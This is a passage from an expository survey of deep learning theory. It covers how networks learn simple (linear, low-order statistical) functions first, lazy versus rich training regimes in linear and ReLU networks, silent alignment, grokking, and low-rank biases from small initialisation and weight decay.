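Two classifiers can have the same accuracy and be right about different examples, so comparing accuracies can't show that a network has learned a linear function. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, used mutual information instead. Let Y be the correct label, F the network's prediction and L the prediction of a linear classifier. I(F; Y) is the number of bits that F reveals about Y, and I(F; Y | L) is the number it still reveals to someone who already knows L. The difference,

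μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains.

Suppose there are two equally common labels and both classifiers are right 80% of the time. I(F; Y) is then 0.28 bits. If the classifiers always agree, the linear classifier explains all of it. If they make their mistakes independently, the linear classifier explains 34% of it.

Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks on four two-class tasks. They used a network with four convolutional layers for the three image tasks and a ReLU network with layers of 256 units for the fourth. The fourth task had 100 Gaussian inputs, and the label depended on whether one weighted sum of them plus the sine of another was positive or negative. The table gives the share of the network's success that the linear classifier explained when the network first matched the classifier's performance. The last column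 gives the share for an equally accurate baseline whose mistakes are random.

| Task | Best linear accuracy | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Sine task | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

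This is good evidence that the networks learn linear functions first, though the abstract's phrase "almost all" of the performance somewhat overstates shares of 0.74 to 0.80. The third row is also weaker evidence than it looks. Many linear classifiers do about equally well on that task, so Nakkiran and colleagues chose one by training it to imitate the network, but they did not train the baseline this way.

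The measure concerns predictions on typical inputs, so the network itself need not be linear. In one small demonstration, a linear classifier agreed with the network on nearly all the data, although the network's decision boundary was strongly curved in regions away from the training data.

After this first phase, the network improved by learning things the linear classifier could not explain. The part the linear classifier did explain stayed roughly constant, even once the network had fit every training example. Nakkiran and colleagues then looked for later stages by comparing an 18-layer network trained on the third task with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. When the 18-layer network matched their performance, these simpler networks explained 0.68, 0.72 and 0.72 of its success, compared with 0.20, 0.31 and 0.40 for random baselines. These stages were less distinct than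 the linear one, and the number of layers is only a rough measure of complexity.

Nakkiran and colleagues left open why the linear phase occurs. Their measure also can't detect an earlier stage in which a network gives the same answer for every input, because a constant answer has zero mutual information with the label. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that networks often pass through this stage. The outputs of their convolutional networks first moved towards the average target output for every image, and only then began to differ between images.

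The linear theory explains well why networks learn the constant output first. Most networks have bias terms, which are trainable constants added to each unit. A bias in the first layer acts like an extra input that always equals 1, which strengthens the mode that all items share. In the earlier example with the canary, salmon, oak and rose, adding this input cuts the half-learning time of the common mode from 1.49 to 0.60 and leaves the other modes unchanged. Rubruck and colleagues proved that deep linear networks learn the constant output first when the data have a suitable symmetry, as the hierarchical tasks in their study do. They also observed the same stage without bias terms when the inputs were correlated. This supports the view that networks learn strong modes first, since the constant output corresponds to the strongest mode.

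### Copies of a dataset that keep only means and covariances

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) made synthetic copies of CIFAR-10 to test whether networks learn simple statistics first. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the real images in each of the ten classes and drew new images from each distribution. The new images' pixel averages and pairwise pixel covariances match those of the real images in the same class, but the new images keep no other structure from the originals.

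Refinetti and colleagues trained a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on this copy and another, from the same starting weights, on the real images. When tested on real images, the two networks had the same accuracy for about the first 50 training steps. Networks trained on two copies that were more realistic, made by image-generating networks, matched the accuracy of the network trained on real images for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

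The means and covariances of the classes determine Σxx and Σyx, so a linear network trained with squared error would learn the same function from the Gaussian copy as from the real dataset. Any linear theory of this kind therefore predicts the same accuracy after training on either dataset, and it must be wrong about at least one of them once the two ResNets' accuracies differ. With batches of 128 images, 50 steps is about an eighth of the first of 200 passes through the data, so linear theory could have been accurate for only a tiny part of training in this experiment.

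The agreement before step 50 doesn't prove that the network was linear either. A network can use covariances in a nonlinear way, as the example with two standard deviations shows.

Refinetti and colleagues found the same progression in several other architectures, including a vision transformer, and in a ResNet18 pre-trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The pre-trained network started with large, strongly correlated weights, so starting from small random weights can't be the whole explanation.

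They also analysed a single unit with a sigmoid activation function as it learned to separate two classes. At first its weights pointed along the difference between the class means. They then turned towards Fisher's linear discriminant, which also takes covariances into account. Finally, statistics involving four inputs at a time moved them towards a boundary that separates the classes perfectly. The boundary was a straight line at every stage, so this is evidence that networks learn simple statistics first, but not that they progress from linear to nonlinear functions.

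Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. They changed the images of one class as little as possible to give them the means and covariances of another class. An edited photograph of a truck might still look roughly like a truck but have the pixel statistics of a bird. A network that ignored these statistics would almost never answer "bird", and random guessing among ten classes would do so 10% of the time. After 1,024 training steps, one type of convolutional network assigned more than 40% of edited CIFAR-10 images to the class whose statistics they had.

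This is more direct evidence than matching accuracy curves, because Belrose and colleagues changed the statistics and observed the effect on the network's answers. They also tested networks on random images that matched only the low-order statistics of each class. Accuracy peaked earlier and lower on images that matched only the pixel averages than on images that also matched the covariances.

By the end of the 65,536 training steps, the networks had become much less sensitive to these statistics, and their accuracy on the altered images often fell below chance. This can be reconciled with the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that networks retain what a linear classifier explains. In real photographs, simple and complex cues usually indicate the same class, so a network can switch from one to the other without changing its answers. In the altered images, the cues conflict. Networks may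 therefore keep the answers they learned early but change how they arrive at them. If so, a linear account of early training would be of little help in identifying the features the trained network uses.

### Transformers trained on text

Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of tokens (words or parts of words) and of token sequences play the same role for text as means, covariances and higher-order statistics do for images. They tested the Pythia language models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, on random text with realistic frequencies for single tokens or for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

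The loss on the single-token text reached its first low point before the loss on the pair text did. Both losses reached their first low points within about the first 256 training steps, then rose until about step 1,024. They then fell again, apparently because the models had learned to infer the statistics of a passage from its earlier tokens.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, extended the test to longer combinations of tokens. They built copies of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, using networks that can represent interactions among only a limited number of tokens. With n layers and a squaring function between them, the limit is 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1. They used networks with two, four and six layers, so the copies captured interactions among at most 3, 9 and 33 tokens.

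Rende and colleagues trained an ordinary four-layer transformer to fill in missing words in the original stories, and measured its loss on each copy. The losses fell together until about step 6,000. The loss then levelled off by about step 10,000 on the 3-token copy and by about step 30,000 on the 9-token copy, but was still falling on the 33-token copy at the end of training. A small GPT-style model, which predicts the next word, learned in the same order. Rende and colleagues acknowledge that the copies may contain some unwanted correlations because the sampling method is imperfect.

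Both studies support the idea that networks learn simple statistics first, but neither shows that transformers begin with a linear function of real text, since even the simplest copy of the stories includes interactions among three tokens. Rende and colleagues came closer in a separate experiment, where they trained a simplified three-layer transformer on artificial sequences with four-token interactions. Its loss plateaued at the level of the best two-token model, then at that of the best three-token model. The two-token model scores each possible missing token using a linear function of the other tokens, so this network did have something like a linear stage.

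### A limit in which networks learn only linear functions

In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to the activities it receives. In *Early learning in large residual networks*, Narovlansky and Hanin (2026) calculated what such networks learn in their first few steps of gradient descent. They let the width and depth go to infinity, then the number of training examples, and finally the input dimension. In this limit the network can learn only a linear function early in training, even though its activation function is nonlinear.

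A simplified calculation for the first step shows why. The change in the output for an input x is an average over the training examples x′, in which each target is multiplied by the neural tangent kernel for x and x′. When N₀ is large, the kernel here is a sum of powers of x·x′/N₀. Let the inputs be independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and let v be a vector of length 1. If the target is v·x, the first power contributes

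(v·x)/N₀

If the target is (v·x)², the second power contributes approximately

1/N₀ + 2(v·x)²/N₀²

With 100 inputs, the coefficient of the linear term is 0.01 and that of the quadratic term is 0.0002. Narovlansky and Hanin found that multiplying the network's output by √N₀ stops the linear part from shrinking as N₀ grows, if the activation function averages to zero over Gaussian inputs. The quadratic part still vanishes, and higher powers vanish faster. If the activation function does not average to zero, the network learns the constant part of the target first, much as Rubruck and colleagues found.

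Narovlansky and Hanin worked out the first three steps in full and conjectured that the pattern continues. In simulations with a partly quadratic target, networks with more inputs learned less of the nonlinear part. The amount learned fell roughly as 1/N₀, where N₀ is the number of inputs, but they call this fit only suggestive.

Narovlansky and Hanin conclude from this result that this kind of limit may be too rigid to model feature learning, not that large networks learn linear functions first. Practical networks do learn nonlinear functions of images with thousands of pixel values. The calculation also assumes independent inputs, whereas neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Some finite ReLU networks do stay linear throughout training, but this is because of their data, as a later section explains.

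### Skills that have no linear part

Some tasks have no linear part. In a parity task with three relevant bits, the answer is whether an odd number of them are on. Knowing one or two of the bits doesn't help predict the answer, so every linear function of the bits is uncorrelated with it. The odd and even examples also have identical means and covariances, so Gaussians with the same means and covariances as the two classes would be indistinguishable.

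Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, used such tasks to study how new skills suddenly appear. As the first section described, their solvable model, calibrated on a single skill, predicted when a ReLU network would acquire the others. The network received 32 bits and a signal indicating which of five parity tasks to perform. Each task used its own three bits, and the kth most common task appeared with frequency proportional to 1/k^1.6.

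The model is a diagonal linear network, which has one pair of weights per input (here, per ready-made parity function) and no connections between pairs. Each skill therefore follows the same S-shaped curve as a mode. The predicted learning time is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency, so the second skill should take about 3 times as long as the first, and the fifth about 13 times as long.

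Nam and colleagues calibrated the model by slowing it 22-fold, because the ReLU network, with 1,000 hidden units, also had to construct the parity functions. In a transformer trained on similar tasks, the times at which skills appeared also depended on frequency as predicted.

If a skill counts as a mode, these results support the claim that networks learn strong modes first. The other two claims do not imply any order here. The order alone is weak evidence for the layered model, because a model with only one weight per skill would also learn frequent skills faster. The long delay before each sudden rise is better evidence for two layers.

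The model matches the ReLU network less well near the end of learning. The network took longer to perfect each skill because several hidden units contributed to it and some of them learned slowly. The model also needs only one example and one pair of weights per skill, whereas the network needed about 800 examples and four hidden units. Nam and colleagues had to fit these numbers too.

Each of the five skills used three bits, so they were about equally hard to construct, which is probably why a single slowing factor worked for all of them. That factor stands in for the whole process by which hidden units find the three relevant bits among 32 and combine them. A linear network given the raw bits would learn nothing from this dataset.

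## How initial weights decide whether hidden representations change

The ReLU network in the parity experiment had to turn its hidden units into parity detectors before it could solve any task. Training doesn't always change a hidden layer this much. In the lazy regime, a network fits its targets through small weight changes that leave its neural tangent kernel almost constant. In linear networks, the starting weights determine whether training is lazy.

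### Equal and unequal starting weights

In the network with two weights, an input of 1 and a target of 1, training never changes w₂² − w₁². If we call this difference λ, the output u = w₂w₁ obeys

du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²)(1 − u)

The square root equals w₁² + w₂², which is also the kernel for this input. When λ = 0, the kernel is 2u, so it starts small and grows with the output. When λ is far from zero, the kernel stays close to |λ|, and the output approaches the target exponentially, as in a model with one weight.

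The table compares three networks that all start with an output of 0.01.

| | Equal weights | Heavy readout | Heavy input weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting (w₁, w₂) | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.001, 10) | (10, 0.001) |
| Final (w₁, w₂) | (1, 1) | (0.1, 10.0005) | (10.0005, 0.1) |
| Kernel, start to end | 0.02 to 2 | 100 to 100.02 | 100 to 100.02 |
| Time to reach half the target | 2.30 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

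A constant kernel doesn't guarantee a constant hidden representation. Both unequal networks are lazy if we judge by the kernel, but the hidden activity, which here is w₁, stays almost constant only in the network with the large input weight. In the network with the large readout weight, it grows a hundredfold but remains too small to affect the kernel. Nam and colleagues give the general rule that when the layers are very unequal, only the one with the smaller weights learns.

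The overall size of the weights has a separate effect, which requires two hidden units to see. Suppose both units have an input weight of 10, and their readout weights are 10 and −10, so their contributions cancel and the output starts at zero. Each weight only has to move by about 0.025 to bring the output to 1, so the hidden activities barely change, from (10, 10) to (10.025, 9.975). If all the weights start at 0.1 in size instead, reaching the same output strengthens one unit and nearly silences the other, changing the hidden activities from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 0.01).

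### The balance condition for matrices

With full weight matrices, the conserved quantity is itself a matrix, and the equations are easiest to solve when it is a multiple of the identity:

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI

Nam and colleagues write this as W₂W₂ᵀ − W₁ᵀW₁ = λI, because they treat inputs as rows and write the network as xᵀW₁W₂. The condition is the same, and a positive λ still means the readout weights are larger.

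In the two-unit example, the matrix's diagonal entries are zero because each unit's input and readout weights are equal in size. The off-diagonal entries are −200 when the weights are 10 in size and −0.02 when they are 0.1. The network with large weights is therefore far from balanced even though each of its units is balanced on its own, which is why the whole matrix matters.

Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022), in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, solved the case λ = 0 for whitened inputs. Their solution also requires the task and the initial function W₂W₁ to have full rank. Instead of following the weights themselves, they stacked W₁ᵀ on top of W₂ to form a matrix Q, and followed QQᵀ. Its blocks are W₁ᵀW₁, which gives the hidden similarities, W₂W₁, which is the network's function, and W₂W₂ᵀ. Up to a choice of time unit, it obeys

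d(QQᵀ)/dt = F QQᵀ + QQᵀ F − (QQᵀ)²

where F has Σyx and its transpose in the off-diagonal blocks. This is a matrix Riccati equation, a type with a known solution. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extended the solution to other values of λ, which add −λ/2 and λ/2 to the two diagonal blocks of F. They assume that the hidden layer is exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers.

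We can find the final hidden layer without the full solution. Multiplying the balance condition by W₁ᵀ on the left and W₁ on the right gives

(W₂W₁)ᵀ(W₂W₁) − (W₁ᵀW₁)² = λW₁ᵀW₁

After successful training, W₂W₁ = USVᵀ. A mode of strength s then appears in W₁ᵀW₁ with a strength q that satisfies q² + λq = s², so

q = √(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2

When λ = 0, q = s. The hidden layer then has the same similarity matrix as the minimum weight-norm solution, however large the balanced starting weights were.

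Braun, Dominé and colleagues trained three networks on a task with a hierarchy of living things, starting one from small random weights, one from large random weights and one from large balanced weights. All three learned the same function. The network with small weights learned slowly, in steps, and the similarities between its hidden representations came to match those in the task. Both networks with large weights showed fast, exponential learning, but only the balanced one ended with the task's similarities. A fast, smooth learning curve is therefore weak evidence that a network's hidden layer has stayed the same.

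### How imbalance shapes the hidden layer

The canary, salmon, oak and rose task from earlier shows how λ affects the final representation. The last two rows show how strongly each network extends a new fact about the canary to another item if we train only the new output's weights.

| | λ = −20 (heavy input weights) | λ = 0 | λ = 20 (heavy readout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| q, common mode | 20.34 | 2.65 | 0.34 |
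| q, animal–plant mode | 20.15 | 1.73 | 0.15 |
| q, each of the two finest modes | 20.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Extension to salmon | 0.005 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Extension to oak | 0.002 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

With heavy input weights, all four modes are almost equally strong, so the items' hidden representations are nearly unrelated. With a heavy readout (large positive λ), q is approximately s²/λ, so the hidden similarities are a scaled-down copy of the output similarities. The extension strengths then approach 2/3 for the salmon and 1/3 for the oak, which are the shares of the canary's properties that each of them also has.

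Dominé and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a similar task. Networks generalised a new feature along the hierarchy when λ was zero or positive, and did so better as λ increased, but failed to when λ was large and negative. They propose the term "semi-structured lazy regime" for training in which the kernel stays constant while the lighter layer takes on the structure of the task. However, when the input and output layers are equally wide, the trained network is most robust to noise in its weights when they are balanced (λ = 0).

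The effect of the initial weights also depends on the network's shape. The canary network has four inputs and seven outputs, so its four hidden units can only produce outputs in a four-dimensional subspace. If the readout weights start out large and random, that subspace generally doesn't contain the targets. Training first adjusts the small input weights to fit the targets as closely as the subspace allows, and the readout then slowly turns towards the targets. Dominé and colleagues call this a delayed rich regime, and the delay grows with λ. In networks that narrow from input to output, a large readout instead leads to lazy learning, and large input weights lead to a delayed rich phase.

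Perfect balance can also stop a network from reversing what it has learned. Suppose the two-weight network has reached (1, 1) and the target changes from 1 to −1. The weights stay equal as they shrink, so they move straight toward the saddle at zero and never reach the new target. With any nonzero λ, the weights miss the saddle. Dominé and colleagues proved the corresponding result for matrices and suggest that differences in λ might help explain why animals vary in how they learn reversals.

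### Silent alignment

The account of category learning assumed that the hidden layer starts out aligned with the task. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, explained why small random weights soon behave as if they had started that way. They studied a linear network with one output, whitened inputs and the target s(β·x), where β is a vector of length 1. Its kernel is

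K(x, x′) = (W₁x)·(W₁x′) + ‖W₂‖² x·x′

While the weights are small, the output is close to zero, and the training equations reduce to

dW₁/dt ≈ sW₂ᵀβᵀ

dW₂/dt ≈ s(W₁β)ᵀ

The readout weights and the hidden layer's response to β amplify each other, and both grow roughly as e^(st). Responses to other input directions barely change. After a time of about 1/s, the growing part dominates the hidden layer, whatever the size σ of the starting weights. The loss starts to fall only when the output becomes noticeable, after a time proportional to log(s/σ²)/s. If s = 1, cutting σ from 0.1 to 0.001 makes this wait about three times as long but doesn't delay the hidden layer's alignment with β.

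After alignment, the kernel is proportional to (β·x)(β·x′) + x·x′ and changes only in size. Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment because the network learns its features before the loss falls noticeably. They proved that the trained network computes nearly the same function as kernel regression with the network's final kernel. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of that input's kernel values with the training inputs. So a network that learns its features can still compute nearly the same function as a model whose features are fixed to the ones the network learned.

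Whitening matters because the early equation for W₁ contains Σxxβ instead of β when the inputs aren't whitened. If two uncorrelated inputs have variances of 4 and 1, and the target weights them equally, the hidden layer first aligns with (4, 1), about 31 degrees from the correct direction (1, 1). It then has to turn while the loss is falling, so the alignment is no longer silent.

Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The kernel aligned with the labels around time 50, while the loss and the kernel's size began to change only around time 300. They saw similar behaviour in a residual network trained on 100 whitened photographs with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

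When the photographs retained more of their natural correlations, a ReLU network's kernel kept changing as the loss fell, and its final kernel predicted the network's outputs less accurately, though still much better than the initial kernel did. The linear theory was therefore right about both the effect and the condition on the data, but ordinary photographs don't meet that condition.

### Training mainly the first layer of a ReLU network

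In a linear network whose hidden layer is at least as wide as the input and output, a large imbalance between the layers' initial weights leads to lazy learning, whichever layer has the larger weights. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) showed in *Get rich quick* that the direction of the imbalance matters in ReLU networks. When the readout starts with larger weights than the first layer, the first layer learns faster, which can produce rapid rich learning.

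In a ReLU network, a hidden unit contributes to the kernel for two inputs only if both inputs switch it on. Suppose a unit has input weights (0.001, 0) and a readout weight of 10. For the input (−1, 1), the unit's weighted sum is −0.001, so it is off. If training on other examples moves the input weights to (0.001, 0.002), the sum becomes 0.001 and the unit switches on. Its contribution to the kernel between this input and itself rises from 0 to 200. Without the ReLU, the contribution would have been 200 before and after the change.

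When a ReLU network's input weights are very small, a tiny movement can change their direction and so greatly change the network's kernel. Large input weights must move further to turn as much, so a network that starts with them keeps nearly the same pattern of active units and fits the data by changing how much those units contribute to the output, which is called lazy learning. If the network has too few units to fit the data this way, it enters a delayed rich phase.

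Kunin and colleagues tested this by training 50-unit ReLU networks on 1,000 examples generated by a three-unit network with 100 inputs. They varied the overall scale of the weights and the imbalance between the layers, and averaged over 16 random seeds. Test error was lowest when the overall scale was small and the readout was heavy, and the kernel also changed substantially in that case. Heavy input weights at the same overall scale made learning lazy at first. The linear prediction for a heavy readout therefore failed in this direct test of the correspondence.

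They also changed the starting weights of LeNet-5, a small convolutional image classifier. They divided the first layer's weights by a factor α and multiplied the last layer's by α, which leaves the initial function unchanged. Over eight runs on handwritten digits, changing α changed how much the kernel moved during training. Changes in which units were active accounted for this movement better than the distance the weights moved did.

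In another experiment, they trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with filters of 15 × 15 pixels instead of the usual 3 × 3, so that the learned patterns were easier to see. Networks that started with smaller first-layer filters learned smoother ones that looked more like edge detectors. All the networks reached similar training and test accuracy, so the more interpretable filters did not clearly improve classification. However, smaller first-layer weights reduced the number of examples that a network with three hidden layers needed to learn an artificial hierarchical task.

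Kunin and colleagues derived their equations for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, so the convolutional results support the mechanism but do not confirm the equations. In deeper networks, when different units become active, the inputs to later layers also change, and their theory does not cover this.

### Delayed generalisation

A network that starts training in the lazy regime and later enters the rich regime can fit its training data long before it generalises. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes this as an explanation of grokking and tests it on a task where both stages can be tracked.

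Their target was ½(β·x)², which depends on only one direction of the input. The hidden units computed h + (ε/2)h², where h is the weighted sum of the inputs. With D inputs, the initial kernel favours linear functions over most quadratic ones by a factor of D/(2ε²), so a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn the target, far more than a network that can turn its hidden weights towards β.

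Early in training, the network therefore fitted its examples partly with a linear function, although the target has no linear part, and test error rose. Later, the hidden weights turned towards β, the linear part shrank and test error fell. This delayed generalisation appeared with 120 training examples. With 50, the network never generalised, and with 500, test error fell along with training error.

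Kumar and colleagues controlled how lazy a network was by subtracting its initial output from its current output and multiplying the difference by α. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the hidden layer stays nearly the same. They divided the learning rate by α² so that networks with different α would learn at the same speed early in training. In a two-layer network, doubling all the starting weights has about the same effect as quadrupling α.

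This is the output scaling that removed the delay described in the first section. The delay shrank gradually as α fell and vanished at α = 0.0001 for the handwritten digits and at α = 0.15 for the transformer trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The two values aren't comparable because the networks have different starting scales.

Kumar and colleagues showed that grokking can occur without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on addition modulo 23, using 90% of the 529 possible pairs and no weight decay, and it generalised late while its weights grew. This is a counterexample to the rival explanation that grokking occurs because weight decay slowly pushes the network from a memorising solution with large weights to a general solution with smaller ones.

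Weight decay can still affect the timing. In the transformer, raising it from 1 to 5 at α = 0.5 eliminated the delay, and raising α to 1.4 brought the delay back. This fits the idea that weight decay pushes a network out of the lazy regime.

Kunin and colleagues changed the balance between layers in a similar transformer. They divided its embedding weights by factors from 0.1 to 10 and multiplied its output by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. The embedding weights convert input symbols into vectors and make up less than 6% of all parameters. Over five random starts for each combination, the transformer reached 99% validation accuracy fastest when the embeddings started small and the output scale was low. The linear theory would not have predicted this, since a heavier readout slows or prevents kernel change in a linear network.

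*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formalises the two-stage account, in which a fast phase leads to the lazy solution and a slower phase leads to the rich one. But a lazy start is probably not the only cause of grokking. Kumar and colleagues found that the transformer with weight decay departed from its linearised version early in training and still generalised late. They conclude that a lazy-to-rich transition is sufficient for delayed generalisation but not necessary. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also describes the causal role of weight size as unclear.

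### When learned features beat fixed ones

Rich learning isn't automatically better than lazy learning. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, worked out when a single gradient step improves a very wide linear network's features. After a step of size η on n examples, the similarity matrix of hidden layer ℓ changes from K to

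K + (η²d/n²)KyyᵀK

where y lists the targets and d = ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6. The first three layers have d = 1, 5 and 14, so the same step changes deeper layers more.

The benefit of the new features was measured by fitting a new readout to both the old and the new features with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Compared with the old features, the new ones multiplied every prediction by the same constant, which was at least 1. This constant partly undoes ridge regression's shrinkage of predictions towards zero, but also amplifies noise. Without a ridge penalty, the old and new features give identical predictions.

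Whether learned features help depends on the data. Bhandarkar and Hanin gave the inputs a variance of 1 in every direction except one, where it was 1 + γ. They defined the signal-to-noise ratio as the squared strength of the target's dependence on that direction, divided by the variance of the label noise. With a fifth as many examples as input dimensions and γ = 10, their theorem guarantees an advantage for learned features at ratios between 0.13 and 0.48. As γ grows, the lower limit falls towards 0.06 and the upper limit disappears. If all directions have equal variance, or the target does not depend on the high-variance direction, one-step features never outperform the original features with the best ridge penalty.

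The last result doesn't carry over to nonlinear networks. Bhandarkar and Hanin cite work by Ba and colleagues showing that a single large step can improve generalisation in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, even when all input directions have equal variance. In both kinds of network, the step adds one direction related to the target. This can only rescale predictions that were already available in a linear network, but in a nonlinear one it also changes which nonlinear functions of the input the readout can use.

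Experiments on fully trained nonlinear networks also show that the best regime depends on the task. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) trained networks on a task based on exclusive-or and withheld one region of the inputs. Networks that started with small weights generalised to that region, but lazy networks did not. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) analysed pretraining and fine-tuning and found that a regime between the lazy and rich extremes can generalise best.

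The effect of a network's width depends on how the weights and learning rates scale with it. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) derives training curves for wide linear networks that start from random weights. When the scaling preserves feature learning, the theory predicts that wider networks perform better and that a learning rate that suits a narrow network also suits a wider one. Both patterns are familiar from practical networks. With the standard lazy scaling, the best learning rate shifts as the width changes.

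Unequal learning rates can create an imbalance between layers even when their starting weights are equal, because the layer with the higher rate changes faster. *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers* (2026) found that equal rates for the two layers of a linear network are not optimal for a single update, but are locally optimal for two updates if the network is wide enough. Conclusions from one-step theories may therefore not hold for the second step.

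Large steps cause a further problem, since the conservation law holds exactly only for gradient flow. Earlier theory found that a large enough learning rate can make a linear network more balanced during training. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tested this in a nonlinear network trained on CIFAR-10. The results only partly matched the theory, as the layers were most balanced at a learning rate of 0.01 and less balanced at higher and lower rates. Smaller starting weights led to slightly stronger alignment, as linear theory predicts.

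## Low-rank weights and the collapse of classes

Small starting weights also affect how many directions a hidden layer uses. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent directions, which equals its number of nonzero singular values. If training tends to produce low-rank weight matrices, this could help explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still generalise. There is some indirect evidence of this tendency. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022) cites several compression studies in which replacing trained weight matrices with low-rank approximations reduced accuracy only slightly.

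In linear networks, a low-rank bias can come from small starting weights or from weight decay. Small starting weights affect the path training takes, while weight decay changes which solutions have the lowest loss.

### Small starting weights

A linear network initialized near zero starts close to the saddle where every weight is zero. It leaves along a direction in which every weight matrix has rank one, then approaches the best rank-one fit to the data. If that fit is perfect, training stops there. Otherwise the fit is another saddle, and the network stays near it until a second direction grows. The rank keeps rising in this way until the network fits the data, a process known as saddle-to-saddle training.

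The bias toward low rank matters most when the data don't fully determine the map. Suppose the training data specify three of the four entries of W₂W₁, so that its rows should be (1, 1) and (1, ?). Training a single weight matrix from zero never changes the missing entry, so the learned matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), which gives it rank two. A network with two weight matrices and tiny, balanced starting weights stays close to rank one throughout training. The only rank-one matrix that matches the three known entries has a 1 in the fourth place, so the network fills in a 1.

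The product stays close to rank one because gradient flow can't leave the set of balanced rank-one weights, as Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) explain in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* points out that many low-rank results assume balanced starting weights, and that there is no reason to expect this of ordinary networks.

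Theorists first conjectured that training a two-layer linear network minimises the sum of the singular values. According to Timor and colleagues, later work refuted this conjecture and found evidence that minimising rank describes training better. The fill-in example fits both accounts, since a 1 in the fourth place gives both the lowest rank and the smallest sum.

The saddle-to-saddle path is easier to analyse in diagonal linear networks, which have a separate chain of weights for each input. In these networks, the number of inputs in use corresponds to rank. Earlier work proved that, as the starting weights approach zero, a two-layer diagonal network jumps from saddle to saddle and ends at the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends the analysis to deeper diagonal networks and to a more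 general two-layer type.

### Weight decay

Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights. For a chain of M weights whose product must be u, this sum is smallest when all the weights are equally large, and it then equals M|u|^(2/M). The same holds for each singular value of a product of M matrices, so the smallest possible sum of squares is

M(s₁^(2/M) + s₂^(2/M) + …)

With one matrix, the penalty is the sum of squared singular values. As M grows, every nonzero term in the brackets approaches 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the rank.

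For example, one map might have two singular values of 1, and a rank-one map might have a singular value of 1.41. With one matrix, the penalty is 2 for both maps. With two matrices, it is 4 for the first map and 2.83 for the second, and with ten, it is 20 and 10.7. If both maps fit the data equally well, a deep network with weight decay has a lower loss with the rank-one map.

This argument doesn't require balanced starting weights. When both layers have the same weight decay, the quantity W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ, which gradient flow would otherwise conserve, shrinks exponentially to zero. But weight decay only determines which solution is best, and training may not reach it.

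### ReLU networks with one hidden layer

Timor and colleagues found that the low-rank bias can fail in a ReLU network with two input units, two hidden units and two outputs, trained on two examples. The input vectors have length 1 and are more than 90 but less than 180 degrees apart, and the targets are linearly independent. The readout matrix must have rank two to fit the targets, so only the input weights could have rank one.

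A rank-one solution always exists, in which the two units have exactly opposite input weights and each is active for only one of the inputs. Timor and colleagues proved that gradient flow from small weights never reaches such a solution. If gradient flow fits the data perfectly, the input weights it reaches have rank two.

Suppose two inputs are 120 degrees apart and their targets are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a unit is active for only one input, its gradient points along that input. If each unit starts active for a different input, the units' weights end up pointing along the two inputs, 120 degrees apart instead of the 180 degrees that rank one would need.

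Weight decay wouldn't help here either. With the best scaling, the rank-two solution has a sum of squared weights of 4, while every rank-one solution has at least 4.62, because units with opposite weights can't both point straight at their inputs.

How far this solution is from rank one depends on the data. The stable rank, which is the sum of squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, equals 1 only for a rank-one matrix. It is 1.33 in the example and would be 1.01 if the inputs were 170 degrees apart. For any fixed dataset of this kind, Timor and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the probability that training ends clearly away from rank one. The bound is 22% for inputs 120 degrees apart.

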